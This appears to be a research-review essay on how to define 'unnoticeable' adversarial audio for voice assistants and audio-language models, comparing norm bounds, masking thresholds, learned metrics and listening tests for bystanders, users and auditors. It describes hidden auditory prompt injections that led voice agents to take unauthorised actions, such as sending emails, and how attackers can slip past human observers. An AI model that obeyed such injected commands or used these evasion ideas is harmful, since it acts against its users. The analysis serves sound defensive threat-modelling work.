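Testing a model with small changes can still reveal a real defect, whether or not any attacker would use them. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying adversarial inputs: to defend against attackers, to find rare failures, and to compare machines with people, who cope far better with such changes. A deliberate search may find a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

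In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues add that these failures show that a model relies on the wrong evidence. A model has this fault if it calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, or if its answer depends on meaningless noise. Like Carlini and colleagues, they regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement.

A model that withstands small changes to its input may still fail on other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of 2018 for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit. The defence failed every time they changed only the background and left the digit clear.

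*Position* describes norm bounds as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and explains why researchers rarely use them for language models. Limiting how much an input can change makes sense when the right answer depends on the input, because a picture of a cat should keep its label only while it still shows a cat. But a model should never give harmful instructions, whatever the input. Similarly, a voice agent that sends an email nobody asked for has made a mistake however the recording sounds, and the observer matters only because they might prevent or discover it.

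Since small-change tests describe only the machine, a threat model also needs a statement about the people who might notice.

### Seven things to state about the observer

- **Who listens.** Age matters for some attacks. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) tested sounds near the upper limit of hearing, and children usually hear higher frequencies than older adults. It also matters whose side the listener is on. Viewers of an illegal boxing stream want the attack to succeed, while a security guard wants to stop it.
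- **For what task.** Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people can detect a change depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look for one. The listeners in *GhostPrefix* had no such motive, because the researchers had told them that the clips were normal.
- **With or without the original.** Someone who has the original can compare the two versions, while someone who doesn't must rely on knowing what such recordings usually sound like.
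- **At what playback level.** In *Sirens' Whisper*, people sat about 1 m from a loudspeaker that produced roughly 70 dB where they sat. In open space, halving the distance raises the level by 6 dB, so someone 25 cm away would hear the same sound 12 dB louder, while other noise in the room stayed the same.
- **With what tools.** The statement should also cover whether the attacker can interfere with the tools. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) warns that attacks have corrupted or evaded aids meant for image analysts, such as maps showing which parts of a picture influenced the model.
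- **How often altered inputs occur.** When they are rare, most alarms are false and people become reluctant to raise any.
- **What miss rate is tolerable.** This depends on the possible damage and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Suppose an observer misses 5% of altered inputs, independently each time. If the first detection ends the attack, for example because the attacker loses their account, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting anything past the observer. An attacker who can make 20 attempts even if detected has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). An observer who is good enough for a service that bans attackers may therefore be inadequate if attackers can open new accounts.

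### Comparing the four definitions

| Definition | What it guarantees | What it misses | Cost | Can an attacker optimise against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | The change is numerically small | When the change occurs, at what frequencies, and whether it alters the meaning | Almost nothing | Yes, by choosing any change within the limit |
| Masking threshold | A hearing model predicts that the change is inaudible at an assumed volume | Errors in the model, unusually keen listeners, filtering, and audible sounds that people would dismiss | A short calculation per clip | Yes, wherever the threshold is too high |
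| Learned metric | A network trained on human judgements predicts a small difference | Unfamiliar kinds of change, and how the clip sounds without the original | Cheap to run, but needs thousands of judgements to build | Yes, by searching for changes that the network underrates |
| Listening test | An estimated detection rate for particular people, clips and conditions | Other people, other tasks and later attacks | Pay and time for every study | Only slowly, by trying clips on people |

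A norm bound gives an exact guarantee, but a norm cannot fully capture what people notice. The size of a perturbation, ‖δ‖, does not depend on the recording it is added to, yet people may miss a hiss under a vowel and hear the same hiss in a pause. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) uses this reasoning to argue that no norm can equal human perceptual distance, though it accepts that resistance to small changes is a reasonable starting point.

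Learned metrics can take the recording into account, and the neural perceptual threat model uses one as its limit. But Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool the classifier and the metric at the same time, which would invalidate any guarantee based on the metric.

Listening tests are the hardest to optimise against, because every attempt takes up someone's time. In the study by Sen and colleagues, each participant spent 33 minutes on average and received $5. But an attacker can easily beat a small test by keeping only the clips that pass. If the attacker plays 40 clips to three friends, and each friend independently notices half of the alterations, about five clips will get past all three by chance. A researcher could select examples for a paper in the same way.

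### Three observers

The table fills in the seven conditions for three typical cases. The entries are assumptions, and anyone assessing a real system would have to check them.

| Condition | Bystander near a voice assistant | User with someone else's recording | Auditor of stored inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who listens | Anyone in the room, including children | The person who wants help with the recording | A trained reviewer |
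| Task | Something else, such as cooking or talking | Following the content, if they play it at all | Finding out whether someone altered the input |
| Original | No | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Playback level | Depends on the loudspeaker, the distance and the room | The user's choice | The auditor's choice, and adjustable |
| Tools | Only the assistant's lights and spoken replies | The assistant's answer, perhaps a transcript | Replay, filters, spectrograms, transcripts and logs |
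| Altered inputs | Almost never | Rare | Rare in routine checks, common after an incident |
| Tolerable miss rate | Close to zero if the assistant can unlock doors or buy things without asking | Close to zero if the assistant can act without asking, higher if it only summarises | Higher if finding one altered clip would expose the rest |

### The bystander

An attacker can make the whole sound from scratch, so there may be no clean clip. Norm bounds and learned metrics would mislead here, because both measure the distance from a clean clip. A masking threshold calculated from a sound file would also mislead, because the attacker seldom knows what other sounds will be in the room. The masking model's threshold in quiet is still useful, because nobody in any room will hear a sound that stays below it for the keenest listener at the closest distance.

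*Sirens' Whisper* aimed for something close to this. Listeners took an ABX test in several environments, and the researchers found no evidence that the listeners could tell background noise from the same noise with the attack added. The test fits the bystander case fairly well because the paper states a distance and a playback level. But the researchers did not run an equivalence test, so the result does not show that the two sounds are indistinguishable, and it applies only to people whose hearing is similar to the listeners'.

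For audible sounds, the best way to define "unnoticeable" is with a listening test in which people are busy with something else and have had no warning. The test should also include ordinary household noises to measure false alarms. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) comes closer to this than most studies because it collected 600 judgements during live conversations with an assistant, indoors and outdoors. Brief artefacts often made participants aware of sounds that were audible but hard to understand.

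Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies of attacks on speech recognition. In one, 10.78% of users thought the audio sounded normal, and in the other, 46% of participants could identify hidden commands. If these people were listening on purpose, as in most such tests, a distracted bystander would probably notice less. The studies also measured different things. An attacker may not mind if a sound seems odd, but a bystander who understands the command can cancel it.

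A voice assistant could make attacks easier to notice by notifying the user whenever it receives a command, a proposal that Gilmer and colleagues mention. The bystander would then have to notice a signal designed to attract attention, instead of a faint hiss. An attacker who waits until the room is empty would still succeed, so serious actions need a confirmation that only the owner can give.

### The user with someone else's recording

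In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recordings meant to sound ordinary to make commercial voice agents take unauthorised actions. They call the changes highly imperceptible to users but tested no listeners, and their ethics statement says the experiments involved no human subjects.

The evidence for stealth comes from spectrograms, sound examples readers can play, and four automatic measures, including signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ. The average signal-to-noise ratio was at least 28.6 dB, so the measured difference had about one seven-hundredth of the recording's power. Speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, where an undamaged clip would score about 4.5. If PESQ is accurate, listeners who could compare the two versions would probably hear some loss of quality.

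But these measurements compared each altered recording with a processed version of the clean one, not with the clean recording itself. So they provide no evidence that people couldn't tell the altered recording from the original, which Chen and colleagues say their threat model requires.

That requirement also seems stricter than their scenarios need. A user who downloads a music clip or receives a recorded conversation seldom has an earlier version to compare it with. In another scenario, an agent fetches audio from web pages or messages on its own, and perhaps nobody listens to it. Human hearing would then not constrain the attack, and a threat model that assumed it did would lead defenders to underestimate the attack.

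When the user does listen, the best definition is a test with single clips. Participants should play each recording once on their own equipment, for an ordinary purpose such as deciding whether to have it summarised. Half of the recordings should be clean and come from the same sources as the altered ones. A testable claim might be: "Adults who play a recording once at their usual volume report a problem at most five percentage points more often when it is altered than when it is clean." The five points are an equivalence limit, which the organisation at risk would have to choose.

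A masking threshold is a cautious substitute. If users couldn't hear a change even when comparing the recording with the original, the changed recording will sound just as natural to them. But a defender who prepares only for changes below the threshold will overlook louder ones that users mistake for the effects of a bad microphone. Signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ are more misleading, because neither predicts whether a user would become suspicious.

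The user may also get a second chance to notice that something is wrong. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested often asked for confirmation before sending an email. A user who had asked only for a summary might well refuse, even if the recording sounded natural.

### The auditor

Later human review can make an attack pointless if the damage is reversible. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment once a teller looked at the image, so an ordinary forgery that also fools the teller may be more attractive to an attacker. But later review can't undo the damage if an assistant opened a door a week ago or sent a file to a stranger.

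An auditor who has an exact copy of the original file can subtract it from the stored one, so they don't need a definition based on hearing. But files often change for innocent reasons, such as compression, so the auditor still has to judge whether the difference matters.

When the original is unavailable, the best definition is a listening test with trained people who may replay, filter and amplify the clips and read the machine's transcripts. No test described so far met all of these conditions. Schwarzer and colleagues came closest in some respects, since their listeners were audio researchers who used high-quality equipment and had the original for comparison. The listeners in *GhostWord* were less well equipped, but they learned where the altered word was after trying to find it. More than 94.7% of their answers then rated the word as clear or understandable. That is good evidence that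 people can still understand the word, but the test did not measure whether it sounded altered, which an auditor would need to know.

A masking threshold would be misleading in this case, because an auditor can remove the sounds that hide the perturbation. Learned metrics usually require the original file, and an auditor who has it can compare the two files directly.

A norm bound may help the auditor decide what to check, though it can't predict what they will hear. For some models, a program can prove that no change within a set distance of an input would alter the answer. If the proof succeeds for an altered input and the original is within that distance, the alteration didn't change the answer. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a system could send inputs that fail this check to a person. The auditor wouldn't need the original, but the method wouldn't rule out larger changes. It can also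 be slow for models that weren't designed for such proofs. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that needed up to five minutes per picture, even for a small image classifier.

Finding the alteration may not solve the problem. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* points out that people sometimes can't replace a recording with a new one, for example when it is legal evidence. It also reports that noise removal and other processing did not reliably remove the perturbation. Listeners rated the quality of these clips 3.01 out of 5 on average, just above the paper's threshold of 3 for acceptable quality. An auditor could therefore still have a person transcribe the recording, even if no machine could do it reliably.
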